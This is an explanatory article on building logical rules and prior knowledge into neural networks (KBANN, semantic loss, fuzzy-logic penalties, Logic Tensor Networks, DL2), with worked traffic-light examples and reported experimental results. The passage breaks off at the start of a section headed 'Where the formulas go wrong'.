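# Putting logic rules and prior knowledge into neural networks: the methods, what they guarantee and how they affect reliability

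## What it means to give a neural network rules

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program reproduces a collection of examples, so a network can learn to recognise pedestrians without anyone writing down what they look like. But training gives the network no direct access to facts that anyone in the field could state in a line, such as that a traffic light never shows red and green together, and a trained network may contradict them. Research on supplying such facts is called neuro-symbolic AI when it combines neural networks with symbolic logic. Informed machine learning is a wider family that also includes equations, simulations and other kinds of knowledge.

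In *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey of the logical branch, Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022) give three reasons for adding knowledge. It can improve performance, reduce the number of examples a network needs, and ensure that outputs comply with the rules. They stress the last reason for safety-critical applications, where the rules amount to requirements on the model. They expect writing down requirements to become a standard step in building learned models, as it already is for other software.

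### From an input to probabilities

A neural network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) starts from the simplest version, in which the activation function is a step function that outputs 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. To get probabilities, designers replace the step with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called "hidden".

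A network that takes a camera image as input might have two output neurons, one for "the light is red" and one for "the light is green". If their sums are 2.0 and 0.5, the probabilities are σ(2.0) = 0.88 and σ(0.5) = 0.62. A program that treats every probability above 0.5 as a yes will then report that the light is both red and green.

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A common choice is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p for each neuron when the right answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no. If the image shows a red light, the loss is 0.13 for the first neuron plus 0.97 for the second, or 1.10 in all. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a logistic neuron with this loss, the rate with respect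 to z is p − d, where d is the right answer (1 or 0). For the "green" neuron, this rate is 0.62. A step of size 1 on its bias alone lowers z from 0.5 to −0.12 and the probability to 0.47. Backpropagation computes the corresponding rates for the earlier layers, and the cycle repeats over many images.

This loss compares each output with its own correct answer and has no term for red and green together. If every training image follows the traffic-light rule, a network with a low loss will usually follow it on similar images, but the low loss doesn't guarantee this for the next image.

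### Rules, constraints and admissible outputs

A rule, in the sense used from here on, is a statement about the task that people supply in advance and that outputs should obey. A constraint is such a rule written in a formal language, so that a program can check it. Logic needs four symbols for this: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" (one or both), and → for "if … then". Let R stand for "the light is red", G for "the light is green", P for "there is a pedestrian" and S for "stop". Two constraints will serve as running examples:

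- ¬(R ∧ G): a traffic light is not both red and green.
- (P ∨ R) → S: if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop.

An if-then statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The second constraint therefore never forbids stopping, so a car that stops on an empty road with a green light satisfies it.

An output is admissible if it satisfies every constraint. Four yes-or-no statements allow 16 combinations, and the two constraints together leave eight of them admissible. In the stopping rule, P and R are concepts, which are intermediate facts that the network infers from the image and that the rule operates on. S is the label, the model's final answer.

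Giunchiglia and colleagues define the general problem in much the same way, as a set of inputs and outputs, a set of examples, and a set of constraints that specify which outputs are meaningful for each input. They distinguish constraints on outputs alone from constraints that tie outputs to features of the input. The traffic-light rule is of the first kind, because R ∧ G is unacceptable for every image. The earliest systems used the second kind, probably because programmers at the time still built many classifiers by hand and had plenty of rules of the form "if the input has these features, it belongs to this class".

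### Kinds of prior knowledge and where it enters

Prior knowledge here means everything a model receives apart from its training examples. Logical rules are one of several forms it takes.

| Kind | Example from driving | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | A light is not both red and green | ¬(R ∧ G) |
| Class hierarchy | Every cyclist is a road user | Cyclist → RoadUser |
| Equation | At constant speed v, distance d is speed times time t | d = vt |
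| Bound | A braking distance b is never negative | b ≥ 0 |
| Known trend | On the same road, braking distance grows with speed | if v₁ < v₂ then b(v₁) < b(v₂) |

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a taxonomy of the field, classifies methods by the source of the knowledge, how it is represented and where it enters the process of building a model. It finds that knowledge can in principle enter at any of four points in that process.

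The first is the data. *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) describes programs that attach yes-or-no features to a molecule, such as whether it contains three fused benzene rings, before a network receives it. People have always chosen features with some care, so *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) counts adding features as informed learning only when the knowledge comes from a source separate from the original data set.

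Designers can also build knowledge into the training objective by adding a penalty to the loss that grows as outputs break a constraint. The penalty influences training but does not guarantee that the trained network will obey the constraint. Knowledge can also determine the architecture, including which neurons exist, how they connect and what weights they start with. Finally, a constraint layer at the output stage can turn whatever the network computes into an admissible output. Dash and colleagues, who deal with data, loss and model, expect designers to combine these methods in practice.

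### KBANN: rules as neurons

One of the first methods, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), builds rules into the network's architecture and is simple enough to work through by hand. It goes back to a 1989 paper by Shavlik and Towell, and *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes it in full. KBANN translates a set of if-then rules into a network and then trains that network on examples. Facts in the rules become input neurons, intermediate conclusions become hidden neurons, and final conclusions become output neurons. Others had described such translations for step neurons decades earlier, and Towell and Shavlik claim only the idea of training the translated network.

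The translation uses a single number ω, set to 4 because that value did well in trials. Each condition of a rule gets the weight ω, and each negated condition gets −ω. The neuron subtracts a threshold θ (a bias with its sign reversed) from the weighted sum. If k un-negated conditions must all hold, θ = (k − ½)ω. If any one condition is enough, θ = ω/2.

The stopping rule splits into two rules, P → S and R → S. Either condition is enough, so both weights are 4, the threshold is 2, and the neuron for S computes σ(4P + 4R − 2).

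| Pedestrian | Red light | Weighted sum minus threshold | Output for "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −2 | 0.12 |
| yes | no | 2 | 0.88 |
| no | yes | 2 | 0.88 |
| yes | yes | 6 | 0.998 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the neuron reproduces the two rules exactly. Rules with negated conditions work similarly. For example, "Proceed if the light is green, it is not red and there is no pedestrian" gets the weights 4, −4 and −4 and the threshold 2. Green alone gives a net input of 2 and an output of 0.88, while green together with red gives −2 and 0.12. The traffic-light constraint ¬(R ∧ G) fits this scheme less well because every KBANN rule ends in a positive conclusion. An exclusion like this can only appear as an exception inside another rule, and separate output neurons for R and G could still both exceed 0.5.

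Before training, KBANN adds inputs that an expert thinks relevant but the rules leave out, adds links of weight zero between neighbouring layers, and shifts all weights by tiny random amounts. Training can then pick up what the rules missed, but it can also undo the rules. Suppose the examples include frames in which a pedestrian stands on the pavement, no light is red, and the label is "do not stop". On the first such frame the network outputs 0.88 where the right answer is 0. With a step size of 0.5, the pedestrian weight drops from 4 to 3.56 and the threshold rises from 2 to 2.44. After three of these frames the weight is 2.89, the threshold is 3.11 and the output is 0.44, so the network no longer stops for a pedestrian. It still stops for a red light, but its output there falls from 0.88 to 0.71 because both rules share the threshold.

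Cross-entropy loss speeds up this correction. Under squared error, the standard loss at the time, the first correction would have been roughly a tenth as large, because squared error barely adjusts a neuron that is confidently wrong. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy so that training could correct their rules more easily.

That was sensible in their setting. One of their two tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes, using rules drawn from the biological literature. Before training, the rules classified none of the 106 examples as promoters, though 53 were. After training, KBANN made fewer errors than any of the six methods in the comparison that learned from examples alone. The gain was largest with small training sets, where its error rate was about 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary network. KBANN needed only about 15 examples to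 come within five points of the error rate it reached with 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. With all the data, its lead on promoters shrank to about four points, and it was two points behind on the second task, finding the places where a cell cuts superfluous sections out of a gene. Towell and Shavlik suspect that the rules for the second task were too sparse to help much, or that they kept the network from a better solution when data were plentiful.

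They also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, but when they inverted 30% of the conditions, turning "must be present" into "must be absent" or the reverse, the network did worse than one with no rules. They advised including anything that might be useful, but added that "it is better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false".

These results measure how well rules help a network classify, not whether the network still follows the rules after training. According to Giunchiglia and colleagues, KBANN's training often corrupts them. A biologist with a rough theory wants training to revise it, but for an engineer who wrote "stop for pedestrians" as a requirement, such a change is a failure. Towell and Shavlik describe an optional term that penalises weights for moving away from their initial values, but they did not use it in the experiments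 they report. In the second task, they did freeze the neurons that only define symbols, such as Y, which means "C or T" in DNA notation. Freezing preserves what a neuron computes from its inputs, but training can still remove the neuron's effect on later layers.

KBANN's rules also cannot be circular. For example, KBANN cannot include both "if the junction is blocked, traffic queues" and "if traffic queues, the junction is blocked", because each conclusion would have to sit in a layer below the other. Garcez and Zaverucha (1999) removed this limit in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* with a system called CIL2P or CILP. It uses a recurrent network, one whose outputs feed back into its inputs, so that the rules apply repeatedly until nothing changes.

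Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the principle with a four-neuron network that encodes "C if A", "C if B" and the fact A. Suppose A means "pedestrian", B means "red light" and C means "stop", and the network starts in a wrong state: no pedestrian, a red light, stop. After two updates it settles on a pedestrian, no red light, stop, which is exactly what follows from the program. Garcez and Zaverucha proved a correspondence of this kind for CIL2P, including for cyclic rules. The proof relates a network to the program it represents, but does not guarantee that the program will survive later training. CIL2P's training follows the same general procedure as KBANN's. *CPUNeSy* (2026), a paper on neuro-symbolic reasoning, places CIL2P and KBANN in a first wave of such work in the 1990s.

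### Four things that "reliable" can mean

Papers on rules in networks often promise reliability, and the word covers at least four properties that can come apart.

Compliance is the share of outputs that are admissible, and accuracy is the share that are correct. If stopping is right in 300 of 1,000 frames, a model that always stops has 100% compliance with the stopping rule but only 30% accuracy. When the rules are true of the data and an output counts as correct only if all its parts are, every correct output is admissible, so accuracy cannot exceed compliance. When the rules are not quite true, this limit may not hold. For example, a model that detects a pedestrian on the pavement and complies with the stopping rule must give the wrong label.

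A network can satisfy a rule even when its concepts don't match their names. A neuron called "pedestrian present" might respond to the stripes of a crossing. The car would still stop in most of the right places, and the constraint P → S would always hold, even though P no longer stands for a pedestrian. Later work calls correct labels reached in this way reasoning shortcuts. The problem already mattered for KBANN. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) tried to extract revised rules from trained networks, and naming those rules required them to assume that training does not much alter what each neuron stands for. The meanings were "usually" quite stable in the networks they examined, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

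The last property is sound behaviour under distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs in use and those in training, such as snow for a network trained on dry roads. Odense and d'Avila Garcez point to game-playing networks with superhuman results that do badly or fail outright after small changes to the game. They take this as a sign that ordinary networks do not learn general principles, which is a large part of the case for supplying those principles from outside. The KBANN experiments do not show whether this works, because their test examples came from the same collections as the training examples. A rule such as P → S still holds in snow, but it helps there only if the network still recognises the pedestrian.

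## Penalties based on the probability of breaking a rule

KBANN put its rules into a network's starting weights, and later training could erase them. A penalty in the loss acts at every training step. Gradient-based training needs the penalty to change smoothly with the network's outputs, but a constraint is either true or false. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) therefore bases the penalty on probability. This penalty, the semantic loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to outputs that satisfy the constraint.

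### The semantic loss on a traffic light

Suppose a network gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" 0.6, and we treat the two as independent. Multiplying gives a probability for each combination.

| Red | Green | Probability | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | no |
| on | off | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | yes |
| off | on | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | yes |
| off | off | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | yes |

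The admissible rows add up to 0.52, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65. For a constraint α and output probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the general formula is

L(α, p) = −ln Σ Π qᵢ,

where the sum runs over all combinations that satisfy α, and qᵢ is pᵢ if output i is on in that combination and 1 − pᵢ if it is off.

Xu and colleagues derive this formula from a list of axioms and prove that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies them all. The example shows the main steps. A constraint that fixes a single output should have the same loss as a label for that output, so "red is on" has a loss of −ln 0.8 and "green is off" has a loss of −ln 0.4. The losses of constraints on separate outputs should add, which gives 1.14, or −ln 0.32, for "red on, green off". Finally, when two statements exclude each other, their values of e^(−L) should add, so the three admissible rows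 give 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.52. It follows that two ways of writing the same constraint always have the same loss, and that a stricter constraint never has a lower one. For instance, "exactly one light is on" has probability 0.44 and a loss of 0.82.

If r and g are the red and green outputs, the loss is −ln(1 − rg). Its rate of change with respect to the sum z inside the red neuron is rg(1 − r)/(1 − rg), which is 0.18 here. The corresponding rate for green is 0.37. Both rates are positive, so a training step lowers both outputs, and it lowers green faster because 0.6 is less certain than 0.8. A step of size 1 on the two biases takes red from 0.80 to 0.77 and green from 0.60 to 0.51, which raises the admissible probability to 0.61.

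The formula does not include the correct label, so a program can compute the semantic loss on unlabelled images. For the same reason, the penalty lowers the red output even when the light is red. Only the ordinary loss, computed on labelled images, can correct this.

### Adding up the admissible outputs

A program can list all four combinations of two outputs, but the number of combinations grows to 2ⁿ for n outputs. One task Xu and colleagues studied was finding paths on a four-by-four grid, whose 24 edges can each be on or off, giving more than 16 million combinations. Adding up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy a formula is called weighted model counting. It is #P-hard in general, as van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. This means that no known algorithm is fast for every formula.

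Many useful formulas have a structure that makes the sum quick to compute, and compiling them into a circuit takes advantage of this structure. The traffic-light constraint can be written as ¬R ∨ ¬G, "red is off or green is off". Replacing "or" with addition gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is too high because it counts the case with both lights off twice. An equivalent formula is ¬R ∨ (R ∧ ¬G), "red is off, or red is on and green is off". Its two branches cannot both be true, so addition is correct. The two parts inside the "and" concern different lights, so multiplication is correct too. The result is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

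A compiler rewrites the whole constraint until every "or" and every "and" has these properties, called determinism and decomposability respectively. It then replaces each "or" with a plus and each "and" with a times. One pass up the resulting circuit gives the admissible probability and one pass down gives the gradient, both in time proportional to the circuit's size. Compilation happens only once, before training, but exact compilation is itself hard for some constraints. Some constraint layers, which exclude forbidden outputs altogether, use the same circuits.

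### The first experiments with few labels

Xu and colleagues first tested the semantic loss on image classification, with the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. Even without labels, this simple rule pushes the network towards a clear decision. If two classes each get a probability of 0.5, the probability that exactly one applies is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If they get 0.9 and 0.1, the probability that exactly one applies rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

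The researchers hid most of the labels in three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), FASHION (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They compared networks trained with the penalty against the same or similar networks trained without it, and against ladder networks, which were then among the best methods for learning from partly labelled data.

| Images | Labels used | No penalty | Semantic loss | Ladder network |
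|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 78.46% | 98.38% | 98.94% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.26% | 98.78% | 99.16% |
| FASHION | 100 | 69.45% | 86.74% | 81.46% |
| FASHION | 1,000 | 80.94% | 89.67% | 86.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.13% | 81.79% | 79.60% |

The gains of 20 and 17 points with 100 labels are large, and the only change was one extra term in the loss. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single run, and the ladder network there had a slightly different base. With all labels, the penalty made almost no difference on any of the three datasets.

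It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the logic. An older penalty that rewards confident predictions, without any constraint, reached 96.27% on MNIST with 100 labels. Most of the gain on digits therefore seems to come from making the network's predictions confident. The advantage of the semantic loss is that it also handles constraints that confidence alone cannot enforce, such as requiring a set of edges to form a path. As image classifiers, these systems are now outdated. Xu and colleagues noted that a competing method had already beaten their CIFAR-10 result by five points.

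### How heavily the penalty should count

The training objective is the ordinary loss plus w times the penalty, where w is a weight that someone has to choose. In the labelled version of the traffic light example, with red on and green off, the ordinary loss alone changes at a rate of −0.2 for the red neuron and +0.6 for the green one, so training raises red and lowers green. With w = 0.005, the penalty has almost no effect, changing the green rate only from 0.600 to 0.602. On an unlabelled image the penalty is the only term, but at this weight it would still take hundreds of steps to change the two biases much.

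When w is above 1.08, the penalty lowers the red output more than the label raises it, so the output falls even though the light is red. At w = 10, a single step of size 1 takes red to 0.44 and green to 0.02. Both are below the cut-off of 0.5, so the program reports that neither light is on. The rule allows this result, but it is wrong. The penalty fades as green approaches zero, so the label will raise the red output again over the next steps, but on an unlabelled image nothing will raise it.

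This is more worrying with the stopping rule. If "red" is at 0.8, "stop" is at 0.5 and there is no pedestrian, the probability of breaking the rule is 0.4. The gradient raises "stop", as intended, but it also lowers "red", so a network can comply with "if the light is red, stop" by no longer detecting red lights.

Xu and colleagues chose the weight w by trying several values on examples held back from training. For image classification, 0.005 was best or nearly best, while they chose 0.5 for the path task and 0.25 for predicting preferences. These values differ by up to a factor of 100, so a weight that works for one set of rules is a poor guide to the weight needed for another.

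Lagrange multipliers replace this search with a weight that changes during training. The designer sets a tolerance ε for the average probability v of breaking the constraint, and the program minimises

ordinary loss + λ(v − ε).

After each round of weight updates, the method changes the multiplier λ by η(v − ε), where η is a step size, but never lets λ fall below zero. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.5, λ grows by 0.215 per round while v stays at 0.48. Once v has dropped to 0.03, λ shrinks by 0.01 per round, which gives the ordinary loss more weight relative to the penalty.

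*Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (2021) plots a training run in which the multiplier grows while the constraint is unmet, which can raise the ordinary loss until the constraint holds again. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) applies multipliers to physical limits in energy networks and to rules against discriminatory decisions. It reports far fewer violations and, in some energy problems, predictions up to two orders of magnitude more accurate. A later variant, *Self-Supervised Primal-Dual Learning for Constrained Optimization* (2022), trains a second network to predict the multipliers for each problem, freezing each network while it updates the other. In all these schemes, the multiplier responds to violations that occur during training. The average violation can also stay within the tolerance while the network breaks the rule badly on a few inputs.

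### Can the outputs be independent?

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.6 assumes that the two lights are independent, but the constraint exists because they are related. Most methods of this kind make the same assumption. Van Krieken and colleagues object to it, and use the same traffic light to explain why.

With independent outputs, the probability of an admissible result is 1 − rg. This equals 1 only if r = 0 or g = 0, so a network that minimises the semantic loss must become certain that one particular light is off. Suppose glare hides the colours and the camera shows only that one of the two lights is on. A sensible estimate is 50% each for "only red" and "only green". Two independent outputs of 0.5 instead give 25% each to "only red", "only green", "both" and "neither". The semantic loss is then 0.29, and training can remove it only by pushing one output to zero, even though the image gives no evidence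 about which light is off.

They prove that, for every constraint, independent outputs minimise the semantic loss exactly when some of them are fixed at 0 or 1 and those fixed values alone make the constraint true. This helps explain why such networks can be hard to train. If the constraint is "exactly one of two lights is on", the loss is zero only at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network that has settled near the wrong point has to pass through higher losses to reach the other, such as 0.69 at (0.5, 0.5).

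A common answer is to condition on the constraint by deleting the forbidden combination and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 then give each of the three allowed combinations a probability of one third. Van Krieken and colleagues agree with this calculation but reply that training on the semantic loss doesn't lead to such outputs, because the loss applies to the network before conditioning. One alternative is a separate output for every combination, which can represent any estimate but needs 2ⁿ outputs. When they tried this on the traffic light example, the results were more varied but still clustered near certainty, so removing the independence assumption is not enough to make the outputs reflect the real uncertainty.

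Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute the diagnosis. They built traffic lights from pairs of MNIST digits, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and labelled each pair by whether it obeyed the rule. For the negative examples, the pairs that broke the rule, they trained the network to give the forbidden combination a high probability. A network that always outputs "red off" then incurs a huge loss whenever both lights are on, so it has to use both digits. With this training they did not observe the bias towards arbitrary certainty, which they attribute to leaving out the negative examples.

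Their remedy works when negative examples exist. But no photograph shows a working traffic light that is red and green at once, and the experiments of Xu and colleagues also used constraints that every correct answer satisfies. Negative examples also can't help when glare makes the image ambiguous, because no pair of independent outputs can represent a 50% chance of only red and a 50% chance of only green. The reply shows that independence can be harmless when the image determines the answer and there are violations to learn from, but the objection still holds for ambiguous images.

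A newer approach assumes that concepts are independent only within small steps. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that starts with every concept hidden and uses a network to reveal them gradually, taking into account those already revealed. On the ambiguous traffic light, the network might first reveal "red" as on with probability 0.5. It then gives green a probability of 0 if red is on, and 1 otherwise. Red alone and green alone therefore each have a probability of 0.5, an estimate that independent outputs can't express. Concepts revealed in the same step are still independent, so the existing circuits remain usable within each step, but the model must run its network several times per image. The paper reports well-calibrated probabilities and the best accuracy among comparable neuro-symbolic models on tasks that include path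 planning from images and rule-based driving.

### The "A but B" rule

Experiments can easily overstate the value of a rule, as a dispute over film reviews shows. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) used a rule to help a network judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Under this rule, a sentence of the form "A but B" has the sentiment of B, so "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" should count as positive.

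Their method uses two versions of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". The teacher is the student's current prediction after a correction for the rule. If p(y) is the student's probability for the label y and t(y) is a number from 0 to 1 for how well y fits the rule (a degree of truth), the teacher's probability is proportional to

p(y) · e^(−6(1 − t(y))).

Suppose the student gives the whole sentence a 0.4 chance of being positive but gives the second clause alone 0.9. In the paper's version of the rule, t is then 0.95 for "positive" and 0.55 for "negative", and the teacher's probability for "positive" comes to 0.88. The student is trained to match both the true labels and the teacher, which is called distillation. The weight on matching the teacher starts at zero and grows over time. The program recomputes the teacher from the student for every batch of examples. After training, one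 can use the student alone or apply the correction one last time and use the teacher.

On SST2, a set of film-review sentences with 1,821 for testing, the reported accuracy was 87.2% for the plain network, 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. Applying the correction to a network trained without the rule gave only 87.9%. Distillation seemed to have moved the rule into the weights. When only 5% of the training sentences were available, the teacher's lead over the plain network grew to 2.6 points.

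Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, repeated the experiment with the published code and the same settings. They first trained a plain network 100 times on whole sentences, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. Its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%, a difference more than twice the reported gain from distillation. They then averaged the results of each version of the method over 100 seeds.

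| Version | Reported by Hu and colleagues | Average of 100 runs | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.2% | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Distillation only | 88.8% | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Correction after training only | 87.9% | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Both | 89.3% | 88.77% | 89.13% |

The averages support the opposite of the original conclusion. Distillation adds about 0.3 points, and nearly all of the benefit comes from applying the rule to the trained network's output.

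Better word representations did more than either. Krishna and colleagues replaced the fixed vector for each word with ELMo, which was trained on millions of sentences and computes a word's vector from the sentence around it. In a second set of 100 runs, with training on whole sentences only, ELMo raised average accuracy from 85.98% to 88.89% overall and from 78.69% to 86.51% on "A but B" sentences. Distillation raised overall accuracy only to 86.11%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The distance between each network's predictions on "A but B" sentences and the teacher's corrected version was 0.27 for the plain network, 0.26 after distillation and 0.13 with ELMo, although the ELMo network had never received the rule.

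The rule is also less reliable than it sounds. Nine people rated each "but" sentence in the test set, and their average rating for "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" was close to neutral. On the sentences where raters agreed most, applying the rule slightly lowered average accuracy. These results cover one rule and a fairly small data set, so they don't show that penalties fail in general. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) has since used the "but" rule where the training labels are unreliable and a rule can help more.

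### Why a low training loss is no promise

A semantic loss below 0.288 on a given image guarantees an admissible answer for that image. If the network reports both lights as on, both outputs exceed 0.5, so the probability of an admissible answer is below 0.75 and the loss is above 0.288. A low average loss gives a weaker guarantee, since with a mean of 0.01 over the training images, the network could still report both lights as on in up to 3.5% of them.

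A loss of zero on every training image does not guarantee that the network will obey the rule on a new image, because no term in the training objective refers to that image. The penalty also stops affecting training once the network fits its examples. Xu and colleagues observed this on fully labelled digits. The correct labels already satisfied the constraint, the semantic loss was almost always zero, and training with it changed almost nothing.

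They also tested the penalty on harder constraints. One network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a grid, and another had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi. The penalty helped greatly in both cases, but many outputs for new inputs still broke the rules.

| Task | Training | Valid outputs | Entirely correct | Single yes-or-no outputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
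| Path | no penalty | 6.99% | 5.62% | 85.91% |
| Path | semantic loss | 69.89% | 28.51% | 83.14% |
| Ranking | no penalty | 2.72% | 1.01% | 75.78% |
| Ranking | semantic loss | 55.28% | 13.59% | 72.43% |

About 30% of the predicted paths were still not valid paths between the required points, and nearly 45% of the predicted rankings were not valid rankings. Accordingly, Giunchiglia and colleagues cite the semantic loss as an example of learning from less data, and cite other work as examples of guaranteed compliance with the rules.

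A network can also have a low loss while relying on a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose "red light" output also switches on for pedestrians. This is harmless under the stopping rule, but can cause a wrong decision if a new rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently.

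## Penalties based on degrees of truth

The semantic loss turns a constraint into a smooth penalty by computing the probability that it holds. Fuzzy logic instead gives each statement a degree of truth, from 0 for false to 1 for true, and computes the truth of a compound statement from the truth of its parts. Logicians use it for vague words such as "tall". Network outputs also lie between 0 and 1, so a program can treat them as degrees of truth and penalise the network when the constraint's truth is below 1. This takes one pass through the constraint, without summing over admissible combinations. Fuzzy logic has several ways of computing "and", and the choice affects how the network trains.

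### Three readings of "and"

All the fuzzy logics below give "not A" the truth 1 − a. For "and", they can use any function whose result doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and equals b when a is 1. The definitions of "not" and "and" then determine "or", because "A or B" is false only when both parts are false. The last column of the table applies the three most common choices to the traffic-light rule, with red at 0.8 and green at 0.6.

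| Reading | A and B | A or B | Truth of "not both red and green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The product reading gives the same 0.52 as the probability calculation behind the semantic loss, but the two can differ when a statement occurs more than once in a formula.

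### Logic Tensor Networks: whole rule sets as an objective

Most rules apply to every input, not just one image. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework for training on such rules, including those with "for all" and "there exists". Each term in a rule, such as Pedestrian, stands for a network that takes a list of numbers describing an object and returns a degree of truth.

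To evaluate the rule "for all frames, if there is a pedestrian, stop", the program first computes the degrees of truth of "there is a pedestrian" (a) and "stop" (b) for each frame, then the truth of the if-then statement. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", which has a truth of 1 − a + ab under the product reading. "For all" works like a long "and", so if three frames score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.37, the rule's overall truth is 0.37 under Gödel, 0.32 under the product and 0.22 under Łukasiewicz. "There exists" works like a long "or", so if an image contains three lights whose degrees for "red" are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, "some light is red" has a truth of 0.7, 0.78 and 1 respectively under the same three readings.

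*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) studies the family of methods that includes Logic Tensor Networks. It defines the training objective as the negative sum of the rules' degrees of truth, so minimising it makes the rules as true as possible. The sum can also include labelled examples, written as statements such as "frame 17 shows a pedestrian".

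Their main example shows how a rule can stand in for a missing label. A network is 0.9 sure that one object is a chair and 0.95 sure that a second object is part of it. It gives the second object 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". Under the product reading, the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest has a truth of 0.61. The gradient of this truth value is 0.77 for "cushion", 0.43 for "armrest" and −0.43 for "chair". Training on the rule therefore pushes the network most strongly towards labelling the second object a cushion, which is roughly what a person would conclude from the same evidence.

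In practice, "for all" covers only the current batch of training examples, so a rule's degree of truth changes from batch to batch. Badreddine and colleagues explain that after training, a prediction takes one ordinary pass through the network. Nothing at that stage corrects an output that breaks a rule.

### DL2: comparing numbers and searching for violations

Many requirements compare numbers, for example "a car should look more like a truck than like a dog". *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) translates such comparisons into a loss. If the rule is t ≤ u, the loss is max(t − u, 0), the amount by which t is too large. "And" adds losses, "or" multiplies them, and "not" reverses the comparison. Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds. The traffic-light rule becomes "red is at most 0.5 or green is at most 0.5". If red is 0.8 and green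 is 0.6, the loss is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

The size of this loss depends on the units. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, point out that DL2 penalizes 21,000 ≤ 20,000 a thousand times more than 21 ≤ 20. For their fuzzy logics, they divide the excess by the sum of the two numbers' absolute values and subtract the result from 1, which gives both statements a truth value of 0.976.

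DL2 also trains on inputs outside the training set. For each training image, it looks for a slightly altered version that breaks the rule. It repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each pixel, adjusts the pixels to bring the image closer to breaking the rule, and limits how far each pixel can differ from the original. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

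This search greatly improved compliance with similarity rules like the one about cars and trucks. A plain network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs complied in 93.7% of cases on unaltered images, but in only 50.5% when the rules also had to hold for nearby images. Training with the search raised compliance on this stricter test to 99.4%, while accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.0%. Applying the rules only to unaltered images during training raised compliance on those images to 99.7% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Each round of training took about ten times as long as for the plain network with the search, and about twice as long with rules on the training images alone.

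In another experiment, a network learned from rules alone, without labels, to predict the distance from a starting point to every node in a small graph. The rules required, among other things, that the starting point have distance 0 and that the distances of neighbouring nodes differ by at most 1. Few tasks have rules that determine the answer so completely. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the correct distances and 0.668 for always predicting 1.

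### Where the formulas go wrong

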